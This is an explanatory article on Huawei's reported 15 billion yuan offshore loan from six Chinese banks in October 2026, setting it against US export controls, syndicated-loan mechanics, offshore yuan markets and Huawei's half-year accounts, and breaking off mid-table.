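# Huawei's 15 billion yuan bank loan of October 2026 and the financing of its AI chips

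## Huawei, its AI chips and how companies borrow from groups of banks

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. It makes smartphones, car systems and network equipment for telephone companies, provides cloud computing services, and designs Ascend, a family of chips for training and running AI models. In October 2026, as its spending on AI chips rose, six Chinese banks lent it 15 billion yuan (about $2.25 billion) outside mainland China, according to *華為傳獲中資銀行150億人民幣離岸貸款* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The story relies on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

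Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1987. According to the company's *Corporate Fact Sheet*, it now employs 213,000 people and does business in more than 170 countries. In 2025 it had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and net profit of 68 billion. Zhang (2026) reported in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* that revenue grew by only 2.2%, after 22% the year before. Cloud computing income fell slightly. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development, nearly three times its net profit. The 15 billion yuan loan equals about four weeks of that spending, so it is small for a company of Huawei's size.

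Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange. The company says it is wholly owned by 169,054 current and retired employees, including Ren, who has a stake of about 0.59%. Legally, however, a trade union committee holds roughly 99% of the parent company's shares. The employees have a contractual claim to dividends and to any rise in the shares' value, which they cannot sell to outsiders. Some scholars have tentatively suggested that Huawei may therefore belong to the state, since a Chinese trade union is arguably an official body. They also point out that an employee committee elects the board and that Ren can veto its resolutions, neither of which fits easily with plain state ownership.

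Huawei is unlisted, so it cannot sell new shares to the public. It pays for its growth with profits, money from employees, and borrowing from banks and bond investors. According to *上半年研发投入1213亿再创新高！华为赌未来，利润先靠边？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Huawei publishes accounts only because Chinese rules require disclosure from companies that sell bonds, and the half-year accounts do not break down research spending. Outsiders therefore cannot see what its Ascend AI chips cost. Huawei's *Debt and Liquidity Summary* for investors lists total borrowings of 239.3 billion yuan at the end of 2025. Another 15 billion would add about 6%.

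### What an Ascend chip is for

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it to set its internal numbers. The finished model then runs every time somebody asks it a question. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The American company Nvidia makes the leading chips of this kind, and Huawei sells Ascend mainly as the Chinese alternative.

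Huawei makes up for slower individual chips by connecting many of them. 凤凰网 reported that in July 2026 Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 1,024 processor cards that together perform a billion billion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format common in AI. That is about one million billion operations a second per card, roughly half the published speed of Nvidia's earlier-generation H200. A customer who wants a lot of computing power from Ascend therefore buys cards by the thousand, and Huawei has to pay to make them before the customer pays for the system, unless it can get money in advance.

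Chinese developers started looking for an alternative to Nvidia because their supply of its chips depends on decisions in Washington, which have gone back and forth, not because they disliked its products. Most of them had written their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it takes engineers' time. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the limits. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January 2026 officials began to consider applications one by one. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping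 them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia was still selling to China when the six banks lent to Huawei, so the later halt in its sales cannot explain why Huawei borrowed. The possibility of a halt might explain it, because Chinese buyers had already been through several policy changes.

### US restrictions since 2019

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules, put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Nobody may supply goods or technology covered by those rules to an organisation on the list without a licence. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) sets a presumption that officials will refuse applications to supply Huawei. The listing also covered 68 affiliates in 26 places, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips.

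The bureau cited a US indictment over Huawei's dealings with Iran as a ground for the listing. A Brooklyn jury decided that case only in November 2026, convicting Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations. The jurors acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and its lawyer promised an appeal (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The case included the allegation that Huawei had deceived banks about its business in Iran, and any foreign bank would have to weigh that before lending to it.

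After the 2019 listing, a factory in Taiwan could still make chips to HiSilicon's design, because the finished chips did not come from the United States. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended US rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with certain American software and technology. It widened the controls on 17 August 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applies them whenever a supplier knows that an item made this way will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so Huawei could no longer have its best designs made abroad without a US licence. The same rule added 38 Huawei affiliates to the list, many of them in cloud computing, bringing the total to 153.

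In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions from Huawei to China as a whole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted the supply to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. The equipment restrictions came first, on 7 October, and five days later the bureau also limited what Americans may do to support certain Chinese chip factories. As a result, Huawei gained customers whom Nvidia could no longer fully serve, but the factories that might make its chips lost access to some of the tools they needed.

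More recent measures cover the use of chips as well as their sale. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risks breaking US law, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in violation of export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance or otherwise deal in an item when they know of such a violation. Companies that do business with the US therefore have a strong reason to avoid these chips, which leaves Ascend most dependent on buyers in China.

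Chinese companies had been able to use American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 another rule took effect to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H200s, very few for a company that trains large models. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule probably adds to the demand for Ascend, but it too came after the loan.

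### How several banks make one loan

A large company often wants to borrow more than any one bank is willing to risk on a single customer. It can instead take out a syndicated loan, which several banks provide under a single contract. Each bank commits to a fixed share, and if one fails to provide its share, the others need not make up the difference. The borrower first chooses one or more lead banks, which negotiate the terms, draw up the contract and then usually offer pieces of the loan to other banks. Afterwards, one bank acts as agent, collecting the borrower's payments and dividing them among the lenders.

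A club loan is a syndicated loan that the borrower places with a small group of banks it already knows, without offering it more widely. This is quicker and more private, and it spares the borrower the embarrassment of a wider sale that attracts few banks. But fewer banks compete to offer a low price.

Interest on such a loan is usually a benchmark plus a margin. The benchmark is a market rate that moves, and the loan's rate is updated to reflect it every few months. The margin is what the borrower pays above the benchmark, and bankers count it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Every borrower in the same market faces the same benchmark, so the margin reflects the banks' opinion of a particular borrower. The banks also charge fees, chiefly an upfront fee at signing and often a smaller one on money the borrower is entitled to draw but hasn't yet drawn.

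A loan's tenor is the time from signing to final repayment. With the same tenor, one borrower may repay in instalments and another may repay everything on the last day.

An invented company borrows 1,200 million yuan for six years from four banks, 300 million from each. The benchmark is 2%, the margin is 80 basis points and the upfront fee is 0.6%, or 7.2 million yuan. In the first year the company pays 2.8% interest, or 33.6 million yuan, made up of 24 million for the benchmark and 9.6 million for the margin. If the benchmark later rises to 3%, a year's interest on the full loan rises to 45.6 million, of which the margin is still 9.6 million. The table shows the effect of the repayment schedule if the benchmark stays at 2%.

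| | Everything at the end | Six equal yearly instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt during the sixth year | 1,200 million yuan | 200 million yuan |
| Interest over the whole loan | 201.6 million yuan | 117.6 million yuan |
| Average time the company keeps the money | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| Margin plus upfront fee, per year | 90 basis points | 97 basis points |

The last row spreads the fee over the time the company has the money. Repaying in instalments costs less interest in total only because the company has less money to use, and each yuan borrowed costs slightly more per year. The third row may matter most to a borrower funding something that is slow to earn back its cost, such as chip development. Neither the third row nor the fourth can be worked out from the loan's size and tenor alone, which are the two facts that reach newspapers most easily.

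A week after the Entity List decision, Huawei sought about $1 billion from a small group of lenders, in US or Hong Kong dollars and with terms of five and seven years, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks $1 Billion in First Big Funding Test After U.S. Ban* (2019). The reporters expected the loan's price and the names of the participating banks to offer clues to how lenders saw Huawei's strength, and both details are worth looking for in any later loan.

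### Onshore and offshore yuan

The yuan trades in two markets. Onshore yuan circulate in mainland China, where the government controls how much money crosses the border and the central bank lets the exchange rate move no more than 2% a day from a rate it sets each morning. People hold and lend offshore yuan outside the mainland, mostly in Hong Kong, where they can exchange them freely for dollars.

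A yuan is worth nearly the same in mainland China and Hong Kong, but the interest rate for borrowing it can differ. Capital controls prevent much of the cross-border borrowing and lending that would otherwise bring the two rates together. Mainland banks usually base the interest on company loans on the loan prime rate, which is derived from what large banks charge their best customers. A lender in Hong Kong can instead use the rate at which banks there offer to lend yuan to one another. That rate depends on the supply of yuan outside the mainland, and it has at times jumped sharply when they ran short.

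"Offshore" describes where the lending takes place and which rates apply, so the lenders need not be foreign. The big mainland banks all have branches or subsidiaries in Hong Kong, and a Chinese company can take an offshore loan in Chinese currency from Chinese banks. One attraction is that the borrower needs less official permission to spend the money abroad or change it into another currency than it would with onshore money.

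### State-owned commercial banks and policy banks

The most important lenders here are state-owned banks, in which the Chinese state holds a controlling stake. They include Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Bank of China and China Construction Bank. The state holds most of their shares, mainly through the finance ministry and a government investment company, while private investors own the rest and trade it in Shanghai and Hong Kong. All three are commercial banks that take deposits from households and businesses, publish quarterly results and lend to make a profit. The Communist Party also has a say in appointing their top managers, and the banks are used to officials telling them which industries deserve credit. An outsider often cannot tell whether one of these banks is lending to a chip designer because it was instructed to or because the company is a good customer.

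The government set up China Development Bank in 1994, together with one bank for foreign trade and another for agriculture, to lend for public purposes such as railways, power stations and favoured industries. The three are known as policy banks, although regulators have since given China Development Bank a category of its own. It is wholly owned by state bodies. It takes no household savings and raises most of its money by selling bonds, which investors buy at low interest rates because they expect the state to back them. The bank can therefore make long-term loans at low rates. ICBC has less room to do this because it has to pay its depositors and satisfy private shareholders as well as the state.

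## What is known about the October 2026 loan

Everything public about the loan's terms comes from one Bloomberg article of 22 October 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Two Chinese-language reports on that article give most of the detail. 信報財經新聞 summarised it the same day, and the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (2026) retold it on 23 October in *时隔六年，华为再获150亿离岸银团贷款*, adding figures from Huawei's accounts. The two reports agree on the main terms, but neither confirms the other because both draw on the Bloomberg article.

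| Term | What was reported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 15 billion yuan | Both accounts |
| Tenor | Seven years | Both accounts |
| Currency | Offshore yuan | Both accounts |
| Lenders | Six Chinese banks, including Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC | Both accounts |
| Purpose | Spending on chips for AI projects, and general corporate purposes | 信報財經新聞 |
| Purpose | General corporate purposes | 观察者网 |
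| Earlier contacts | Tentative approaches to several multinational banks | Both accounts |
| Previous offshore loan | HK$11.8 billion in 2020 | 观察者网 |

The 2020 figure comes from Bloomberg's own loan data, and the rest comes from the unnamed people. They were probably close to the deal, since they knew the loan's exact length and could name lenders, but this is a guess. Neither account quotes Huawei or any of the banks.

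观察者网 calls the deal a syndicated loan. It looks more like a club loan, a term neither account uses, because it has six lenders, all Chinese, and no wider sale to other banks has been reported.

### AI chips, state banks and $2.3 billion

Some headlines and summaries went further than the terms in the table. *Huawei obtém US$ 2,3 bilhões em empréstimo de seis bancos chineses* (Rockweew, 2026), published on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, described the financing as aimed at the Ascend line. The article listed a Huawei fan site as its source, so it is at least two steps removed from Bloomberg's article.

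The idea that the loan is for AI chips may come from a mistranslation of the word "as". The web address of Bloomberg's article, which Rockweew linked to, contains the phrase "offshore loan as chip spending soars". Here "as" means that the two things happened at the same time, not that the loan was for chip spending. The opening sentence in 信報財經新聞 has Huawei obtaining the loan "for use in" chip spending, then ends with the verb "soars", which doesn't fit grammatically. A mistranslation would explain that. 信報財經新聞 then adds that the money will "also" go to general corporate purposes, while 观察者网 gives only general corporate purposes.

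"General corporate purposes" is a stock phrase in loan contracts that lets the borrower spend the money on almost anything in its ordinary business. Huawei also gave this purpose, along with working capital, when it sought the equivalent of $1.5 billion some years ago, according to Huawei Update's *Huawei sought loan financing equivalent to $1.5 billion*. The safest reading is that Huawei may spend the 15 billion yuan on chips, but nobody has shown that it must. The distinction matters less than it seems, because if Huawei pays wages with the loan, it has that much more of its own cash left for chips.

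The evidence doesn't establish that all six lenders are state banks. *Huawei obtiene préstamo por US$2.300 millones de bancos estatales chinos* (Romero, 2026) describes them as six Chinese state banks but names only the same three as the other reports. Those three are state-controlled. The Chinese accounts use a term for the group that means "Chinese-funded banks", which distinguishes them from foreign banks but doesn't specify who owns them. China has sizeable commercial banks with mostly private shareholders, and one or more of these could be among the three unnamed lenders.

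It is also not known how the six banks divided the loan. If they lent equal amounts, each provided 2.5 billion yuan, or about $375 million, and the three unnamed banks provided half the money. That would be a modest amount for the big banks. ICBC agreed to lend $3 billion to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin, in September 2026, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*.

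The dollar figure is a matter of rounding. Two of the articles contain conversions from which the exchange rate can be worked out:

- 观察者网 converted HK$11.8 billion into 10.06 billion yuan, which makes a Hong Kong dollar worth 0.853 yuan. In the ByteDance story, 信報財經新聞 used a rate of about 7.80 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, a rate that hardly moves because Hong Kong's authorities hold it in a narrow band. Multiplying the two gives 6.65 yuan per US dollar, and 15 billion yuan comes to $2.256 billion.
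- Rockweew converted yuan and dollars into Brazilian reais at the closing rates of 21 October. His figures imply about 6.68 yuan per dollar, or $2.245 billion.

The first result rounds up to $2.3 billion and the second rounds down to $2.2 billion. Both are close to $2.25 billion, which is the better figure to use. Converting the headline $2.3 billion back at 6.65 yuan to the dollar gives 15.3 billion yuan, 300 million more than Huawei borrowed.

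Later reports also made Huawei's contacts with foreign banks sound more substantial. 信報財經新聞 describes them as exploratory approaches to several multinational banks before Huawei settled the loan. Romero calls them intense negotiations. 观察者网 writes that Huawei chose the Chinese group in the end, which suggests that it had rival offers. Exploratory approaches could have led to such offers, but the foreign banks may equally have declined when first approached, and US sanctions give them reasons to.

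### What the reports leave out

Huawei has not disclosed the loan's interest rate or its specific plans for the money, according to 观察者网. The rate is the most important missing figure because it would be the clearest sign of how risky the banks think Huawei is. The fees and repayment schedule are also missing, and it is unclear whether Huawei has drawn the whole amount or only has the right to draw it.

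It is also unclear which Huawei company signed the loan. 观察者网 writes that Huawei Technologies Co. obtained it, but journalists commonly use that name for the whole group. Huawei (2013) announced an earlier five-year loan and credit line worth $1.5 billion for one subsidiary, Huawei Tech. Investment Co., with a guarantee from another, Huawei International Pte. Ltd. A guarantee of this kind obliges the guarantor to pay if the borrower doesn't. For the later $1.5 billion request described by Huawei Update, the group's parent company instead provided a letter of comfort, a statement of support that usually stops short of a binding promise to pay. The banks in 2026 may have had a guarantee, a letter of comfort or neither, and the difference would matter a great deal if they lent to a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

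Huawei has no listed shares, so it can keep private any conditions on its loan that a company listed in Hong Kong would have to disclose. Guangdong Investment, a listed company that the Guangdong provincial government controls, disclosed a HK$3 billion bank loan on 21 October, in the same week as Huawei's loan. 睿思网's *粤海投资获30亿港元一年期定期贷款* (2026) reports that the loan runs for up to 364 days and that the company will use it to refinance debt and cover short-term needs. The provincial government must keep ultimate control, and its Hong Kong holding company must keep at least 51% of the shares. If either condition fails, the whole loan falls due immediately. Hong Kong's listing rules require the company to repeat this information in later reports for as long as the conditions apply.

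No fuller account of the loan appears to have come out by early December 2026. Huawei's annual report for 2026, which should follow in spring 2027 if the company keeps to its usual schedule, will probably include the loan in total borrowings but may not list it separately.

### What a percentage point costs

The interest rate is unknown, but each percentage point would cost Huawei 150 million yuan a year on the full 15 billion yuan. If Huawei repays all the principal at the end of the seven-year term, each percentage point would cost 1.05 billion yuan in total.

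If Huawei repaid the loan in seven equal yearly instalments, it would pay about 2.14 billion yuan at the end of each year. It would owe 15 billion yuan during the first year, 12.86 billion during the second, and so on down to 2.14 billion in the last. These balances add up to 60 billion yuan, so each percentage point of interest would cost 600 million yuan over the life of the loan. The table applies this to a few possible rates, none of which comes from the reports.

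| Interest rate | First-year interest | Total if repaid at the end | Total with equal yearly repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 million yuan | 1.05 billion yuan | 0.6 billion yuan |
| 2% | 300 million yuan | 2.1 billion yuan | 1.2 billion yuan |
| 3% | 450 million yuan | 3.15 billion yuan | 1.8 billion yuan |
| 4% | 600 million yuan | 4.2 billion yuan | 2.4 billion yuan |

These are small sums for Huawei. One percentage point on the loan in the first year equals about 0.2% of the company's 2025 net profit, or seven hours of that year's research spending. Ten basis points on the margin come to 15 million yuan a year. Huawei may therefore have cared less about the exact price than about getting the money for up to seven years. This is an inference, but the term looks generous next to other borrowers' deals from the same season. ByteDance's loan runs for three years, with a possible extension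 to five.

### Why borrow yuan outside China?

Neither account explains why Huawei chose this currency or market. The possible reasons below are inferences from market conditions, Huawei's business and Chinese rules.

Cost is the obvious reason to borrow in yuan. In late October 2026, dollar borrowing was still expensive worldwide and sales of offshore yuan bonds had reached a record, according to 金融界's *人民币融资火到非洲，10亿美元银团贷浮出水面* (2026). The African Export-Import Bank, a Cairo-based lender that finances African trade, was planning to borrow $1 billion for three years, partly in offshore yuan for the first time. On the dollar part, it planned to offer 125 basis points over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, the main dollar benchmark. The margin would fall to 115 if the bank's credit rating rose and increase to 150 if the rating fell. The yuan part would carry a fixed rate, which the bank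 had not yet set. The deal suggests that borrowers with no natural link to the yuan found it attractive, but it doesn't show how much they expected to save. It also doesn't show the price of Huawei's loan, which has a quite different tenor and legal risks.

Other Chinese companies were borrowing in the same market. Cheng (2026) reported in *Tencent, State Grid and ASUS tap debt markets* that Tencent, the internet company, and State Grid, the electricity network operator, had sold bonds in US dollars, offshore yuan and Australian dollars. Tencent raised $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan, according to a headline on 睿思网. Its yuan notes alone raised over 70% more than Huawei's loan, so 15 billion yuan was not an unusual amount for investors and banks to provide.

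Borrowing yuan at a low interest rate isn't necessarily a cheap way to get dollars. Suppose Huawei could borrow yuan at 2.5% and dollars at 5%, both invented rates, and needed dollars for a year. It borrows 15 billion yuan and changes them at 6.65 yuan per dollar into $2.256 billion. To protect itself if the yuan rises, it also signs a contract fixing the rate at which it will buy yuan back. Traders set that rate to roughly cancel the difference in interest, so here it would be about 6.492 yuan per dollar. After a year Huawei owes 15.375 billion yuan, which it buys for $2.368 billion. That is 5% more than it received, the same as if it had borrowed dollars. Huawei could skip the contract, but it would then be betting that the yuan won't rise.

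The saving is more certain for a company that earns and spends yuan, as Huawei does. Its sales in China were 616.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to 观察者网, or 70% of its revenue. Borrowing in yuan removes the risk that a stronger dollar would make the debt harder to repay from those sales. If Huawei had borrowed the same amount in dollars, a 5% rise in the dollar would add about 750 million yuan to the debt, as much as an extra percentage point of interest would add over five years.

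But borrowing offshore makes more sense if Huawei wants to use at least some of the money abroad, since it could borrow yuan for use in China at home. Its business is growing faster abroad. In 2025 sales rose 15.7% in the Asia-Pacific region outside China and 8.8% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, against 0.2% in China. 观察者网 also lists several of Huawei's recent moves abroad alongside the loan, but does not claim that the loan pays for them. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud division began to offer access to AI models in nine countries, including Singapore, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. In September it announced that a computing service built on Ascend 950 chips would go on sale outside China on 30 November.

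If the loan does pay for data centres abroad, it could fund both overseas expansion and AI chips. A Huawei subsidiary setting up a data centre abroad needs servers, which Huawei makes in China. The subsidiary could pay for the servers in offshore yuan and exchange the rest of its loan for a currency that local builders and power companies accept. This is speculation, but it would explain the choice of an offshore yuan loan better than cost alone.

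Chinese rules may also have made it easier for the banks to provide the yuan. A bank branch in Hong Kong can collect yuan deposits locally or get yuan from its head office on the mainland. On 26 February 2026 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued a notice on such cross-border lending between financial institutions. *Spring Breeze on the Shore*, written by Zheng, Ying and colleagues for clients of the law firm Han Kun, explains that the notice caps a mainland bank's net yuan lending to institutions abroad, including its own overseas branches. For a Chinese-owned bank the cap is 6% of Tier 1 capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' money that can absorb losses. A bank with 1 trillion yuan of Tier 1 capital could have up to 60 billion yuan of net lending outstanding, and a one-sixth share of Huawei's loan would take up about 4% of that.

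The loan might not count toward the cap at all. The notice exempts yuan that a mainland bank lends to an offshore bank for onward lending to an offshore company, which an earlier notice regulates. The central bank added this exemption after publishing a draft in September 2025. It also dropped a proposed one-year limit on all lending of this kind. Zheng and colleagues point out, however, that the limit still applies to one common form, in which a mainland bank finances an offshore bank's yuan account. A Hong Kong branch that relied on such credit to fund a seven-year loan would have to renew the credit at least six times, so it would have good reason to charge Huawei a floating rate and pass on any increase in its own costs.

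The notice came eight months before the loan, so the two could be connected, but neither account of the loan links them. The exemption covers loans to companies outside the mainland, so whether it applies also depends on the borrower, which is unnamed. An offshore subsidiary of Huawei could qualify, but the main company in Shenzhen could not.

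## Why Huawei borrowed: its accounts for the first half of 2026

Huawei had 154.9 billion yuan in cash on 30 June 2026, about ten times what it borrowed in October. It has not explained why it wanted more. The most likely reasons are that its business was using more cash than it brought in, and that much of its recent debt was due within a year. Both are inferences from its half-year report, published on 31 August, and its list of bonds.

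Huawei's 154.9 billion yuan in cash is also modest for a company of its size. It paid suppliers 425.2 billion yuan in the first six months of 2026, so the cash would cover about 66 days of those payments, with nothing left for wages or taxes.

### Higher revenue, lower profit

*华为上半年营收同比增10%至4678亿，归母净利234亿，研发投入超1200亿* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the main figures. Operating cash flow, in the last row below, is the cash a company receives from its ordinary business minus the cash it pays to run that business.

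| Billion yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 427.0 | 467.8 | +9.55% |
| Cost of goods and services sold | 224.3 | 252.1 | +12.4% |
| Research and development | 97.0 | 121.4 | +25.2% |
| Net profit | 37.2 | 23.8 | −36.0% |
| Operating cash flow | 31.2 | −39.9 | down 71.1 billion |

Higher research spending reduced profit more than higher parts prices did. At the same shares of revenue as a year earlier, research spending would have been 15.2 billion yuan lower, and the cost of goods and services sold would have been 6.4 billion yuan lower.

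Memory chips account for some of that 6.4 billion. A source close to Huawei blamed higher prices for components such as storage chips, along with research spending, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026). Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%* (2026) also cites a changing product mix, which would mean that Huawei sold relatively more of its lower-margin products. Component costs hurt Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, too. Its third-quarter net profit fell 68%, mainly because of those costs and stiffer competition, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026).

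Several smaller items also reduced profit. Administrative expenses rose by 5.9 billion yuan and financing costs nearly doubled to 5.3 billion. Other income, which includes government grants, fell by 4.4 billion, according to *华为2026年上半年钱花哪了？* (周 and 吴, 2026) in the business magazine Caijing. Together, the changes in revenue, costs and other income would have cut operating profit by almost 25 billion yuan, but it fell by only 12 billion. Other items must therefore have improved by nearly 13 billion, possibly through investment gains or smaller write-downs. If so, Huawei's main business did worse than the 36% fall in net profit suggests.

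### How buying parts uses up cash

A company can run short of cash while making a profit. Suppose it buys 1,000 memory chips at 100 yuan each. It now has 100,000 yuan less cash and 100,000 yuan more inventory, and its profit hasn't changed. If it then sells 400 devices with one chip in each, it deducts the chips' 40,000 yuan cost from its profit. The other 60,000 yuan stays on its books as inventory until it sells the remaining chips in devices.

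Now suppose the price of a chip rises to 150 yuan and the company can't charge more for its devices. It earns 50 yuan less on each device that contains one of the new chips. It also needs 50% more cash to keep the same number of chips in its warehouse. Buying early delays the loss of profit, but the company has to spend the cash sooner. If chip prices fall or the parts become obsolete, it has to write down their value and take the loss then.

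Huawei's inventory rose by 82.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, from 195.0 billion to 277.5 billion, about twice the increase for 2024 and 2025 combined. Compared with the first half of 2025, payments to suppliers rose by 110.9 billion yuan, while cash from customers rose by only 39.4 billion. The difference accounts for almost all of the decline in operating cash flow.

Huawei's cash nevertheless rose slightly over the six months. The table shows how, using the cash flows that 李 lists.

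| Cash movement, first half of 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | −39.9 |
| Profit distributions | −74.7 |
| Investments, mostly sales of financial assets | +48.3 |
| New loans minus repayments | +56.7 |
| New bonds minus repayments | +0.3 |
| Other financing | +16.7 |
| Change in cash, before exchange-rate effects | +7.4 |

The "other financing" row is the total minus the listed items. It could be money employees paid for new shares, but that is a guess.

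Profit distributions used more cash than the business itself did. They go mostly to employees who hold Huawei's shares, and they exceeded the company's net profit for all of 2025. Huawei could have avoided the October loan by paying out a fifth less. But its staff presumably count on the money as part of their pay, and a company competing for chip engineers would have good reason to borrow before cutting the payout. Huawei had already reduced it from 81.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025.

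### Stockpiling for a long contest

周 and 吴 describe the half-year results as "战略蓄水" (roughly, "strategic water storage"). In their reading, Huawei is using its profit, cash and borrowing capacity to fund research and build up physical stock so that it can withstand US pressure for years.

Huawei probably meant to build up its stock, rather than being left with goods it couldn't sell. A company with unsold goods piling up would normally order less, but Huawei's payments to suppliers rose 35%. Its phone shipments in China also rose 19% in the second quarter, according to Yicai Global, while the market as a whole shrank. They grew again in the third quarter, although the market fell 15.4%, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

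It is harder to show that Huawei's inventory is a reserve against sanctions. ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of network equipment, increased its inventory by 57% in the first nine months of 2026 and attributed the rise to purchases of materials. Its operating cash flow fell by 60% (张, 2026, *中兴通讯Q3净利润增394.46%，前三季度扣非净利仍下滑27.46%*). The US government banned exports to ZTE for some months in 2018, so ZTE may have been guarding against new restrictions too. But any electronics company that expects memory prices to rise has a reason to buy early. Some of the rise in Huawei's inventory may also be due to higher prices for parts rather than a larger number of them.

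Another possibility is that Huawei was stocking up on parts as usual before launching new products. It was preparing to ship its latest Ascend chips in bulk in the second half of the year, and a new phone chip was due in the autumn. Huawei would recover the money spent on parts for this winter's products within months, so a short loan would be enough to pay for them. A seven-year loan would better fit a reserve that Huawei intends to keep for years, because the money stays tied up for as long as the reserve lasts.

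Bloomberg's statement that Huawei's chip spending was soaring may well be right, but the half-year report isn't detailed enough to check it. The report does not divide inventory into raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods, or show how much of the inventory or research spending is for AI chips. Any memory chips in the inventory could be for phones, which also need them. Huawei has promised to spend more on research in areas including network connections, computing, cloud services, consumer devices, driving systems and AI, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026).

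### Cash and debt

Huawei had much more cash relative to its debt when it was last borrowing regularly abroad. At the end of 2018, its cash was about 2.6 times its total borrowings, according to BusinessLIVE's *Huawei seeks $1bn in funding, four months after getting $2bn loan*. On 30 June 2026, its cash was about 0.6 times its loans, which totalled 257.0 billion yuan (56.0 billion short-term and 201.0 billion long-term). Including bonds, its total debt was roughly 295 billion yuan and the ratio was about 0.5.

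Most of the decline came before 2026. The cash flows above imply that Huawei started the year with about 147 billion yuan, already only 0.6 times its total borrowings of 239.3 billion. Stockpiling in 2026 weakened its cash position somewhat further.

The ratio leaves out investments that Huawei could sell quickly. The company had 827.7 billion yuan of current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within about a year. Subtracting cash, inventory and what customers owe or will owe for work under way leaves 235 billion. Some of that is probably prepayments and similar items, so it is an upper limit for short-term investments. If all of it were investments, Huawei's cash and investments would have been 1.5 times its bank loans, or 1.3 times its total debt. That is comfortable enough, and there is no sign that Huawei was struggling to pay its bills. The 2018 ratio also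 counts only cash, so the omission doesn't explain the fall since then.

Huawei was also using up those investments. It reduced its holdings of tradable financial assets by 66.5 billion yuan in six months, according to 周 and 吴. It couldn't do that indefinitely, and borrowing was the obvious alternative.

Cash stuck abroad is not a good explanation for the loan. At the end of 2024, Huawei had only 1.6 billion yuan in foreign countries with currency controls or similar restrictions, according to its annual filing for bond investors.

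### Short debts and a long loan

The most striking change on Huawei's balance sheet was in its short-term loans, which rose from about 10 million yuan at the start of 2026 to 56.0 billion yuan six months later. Huawei was funding a large part of its spending with money it had to repay within a year.

It also sold 26 billion yuan of bonds in mainland China between April and August. Huawei's *Outstanding Debt Instruments* gives the terms:

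| Sold in 2026 | Amount | Yearly interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | 12 billion yuan | 1.32–1.37% | 28–30 December 2026 |
| June | 6 billion yuan | 1.48% | June 2029 |
| August | 8 billion yuan | 1.49–1.50% | August 2029 |

These rates are very low. Huawei paid 3.05% on a three-year bond it sold in April 2023, about twice what it paid in August 2026. At such rates, borrowing while holding a large amount of cash costs little, because the cash earns some interest. A company under sanctions has more reason than most to do this, since it can't be sure lenders will be available when it needs them.

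None of the 2026 bonds lasts longer than three years, however, and nearly half of the money they raised is due at the end of December. Another bond, for 3 billion yuan, falls due in January 2027, and a $500 million bond, worth about 3.3 billion yuan, falls due in February. Including the short-term loans, Huawei had to repay or renew at least 74 billion yuan in the year after June 2026, almost half its cash.

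A seven-year loan makes sense in that position because Huawei can use it to replace debt that is about to fall due, which "general corporate purposes" would normally allow. The bonds due between late December and February come to 18.3 billion yuan, 3.3 billion more than the loan. The $500 million bond is the closest match because, like the loan, it is offshore debt. Nobody has reported that Huawei plans to do this. If it does, the loan will help pay for chips mainly by freeing other cash.

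The table compares the loan with the half-year figures.

| Huawei's accounts, first half of 2026 | Billion yuan | The 15 billion yuan loan in comparison |
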